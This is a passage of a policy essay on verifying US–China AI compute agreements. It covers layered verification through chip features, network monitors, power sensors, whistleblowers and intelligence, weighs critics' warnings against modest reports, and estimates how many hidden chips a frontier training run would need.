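Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four claims: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that the host has no large stock of hidden chips. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that is easiest to fake. If the verifier would catch a false training record 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the government would build the hidden data centre, and the whole system would have only a 20% chance of catching it.

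Their remedy is to check all four claims in six largely independent ways, which they call layers:

1. Security features inside the chips produce signed records of the work.
2. Devices on the network cables record samples of the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors measure power use and similar signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way to report violations.
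5. Interviewers question employees and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies gather evidence of their own.

Weak chip features matter less in this system, because a state that falsified its chips' records would also have to make the power readings and network data agree with them, and keep everyone involved quiet. If three layers each had a 50% chance of revealing a violation and failed independently, at least one would reveal it 87.5% of the time. Real layers would be more likely to fail together. For example, interviews and whistleblower programmes would both fail if only a few very loyal people knew about the violation.

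Chips that only report would weaken the system against hidden data centres, because the verifier won't notice missing reports from a chip it doesn't know about. In Baker and colleagues' design, the chip-based layer solves this with chips that block forbidden work, possibly by slowing down unless they receive regular approval. That comes close to the remote shutdown China fears. In a milder version they mention, a few known chips belonging to the host grant the approvals, and the verifier can only watch the requests. The host would keep control, but it would need well-protected backups in case someone sabotaged the approving chips. Without such a scheme, the other five layers have to find the hidden chips.

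The layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, but their effectiveness is uncertain and they would be politically awkward. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign body about a secret data centre would probably be committing a serious crime, unless the agreement protected such reports and China honoured that protection. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

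### Whether modest reports are better than none

Critics fear that governments will trust limited features too much. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore an adversary's countermeasures could create a "false sense of security" and delay better protection. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if only selected data centres have verification devices, each government could suspect the other of training forbidden models elsewhere, and the race could continue in secret.

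Yet Aarne and Petrie also argue for starting small. Developers could publish verified facts about particular training runs without a treaty. If everyone could see that rivals were following certain norms, they would feel less pressure to break them, and the practice could grow into a formal agreement. Ansari, too, opposes waiting for an ideal treaty.

The features most useful to a verifier may be the ones the host won't accept. For an agreement between two states such as the United States and China, Ansari's taxonomy favours location tracking and rates remote disablement highly. The Cyberspace Administration of China named both functions in its complaint about Nvidia. This supports the view that modest reports are the only kind both sides would accept, but that view is a political forecast, and such forecasts have been wrong before. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades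 before it agreed in 1987 to let American inspectors into its missile sites.

The value of a limited report depends on what the verifier does after the report passes. If the verifier keeps using spies and satellites, even a weak report adds some evidence and has little downside. If it reduces that effort, or restrains its own developers because of the report, an undetected violation could do real harm. The critics are therefore right about limits on frontier training, where one secret model might change the balance of power. Their argument is much weaker against an exchange of information that neither side relies on.

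### An agreement to fit each package

Compute reports alone could support that kind of exchange. Each government could choose a few civilian data centres and report on them for a trial period, without limiting anyone's training. The trial would test the devices and show how often honest sites failed to report. Later, the same reports could support a cap on total operations at declared sites, as long as a breach elsewhere wouldn't be very dangerous.

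If the reports also included cluster size, the two states could promise to notify each other of any declared cluster above an agreed size, or promise not to build one. Inspectors could check this before the chips had any new functions. The promise would give warning of large civilian projects, but it couldn't support a limit on single models unless the permitted clusters were small and the agreement also capped their total number.

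Joint monitors and re-running could help verify a limit on the compute that goes into one model at a declared site, or a rule that a model must pass certain tests before its developer trains it further. To apply either rule to a whole country, the verifier would also need to know how many chips the country has, and a lower limit would require a more accurate count. About 8,000 hidden chips running at 40% of peak for a year could train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while a model with 10<sup>27</sup> would take about 79,000. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls. A higher limit would be easier to verify, but it would permit more powerful models, and better algorithms would keep increasing what developers could achieve below it.
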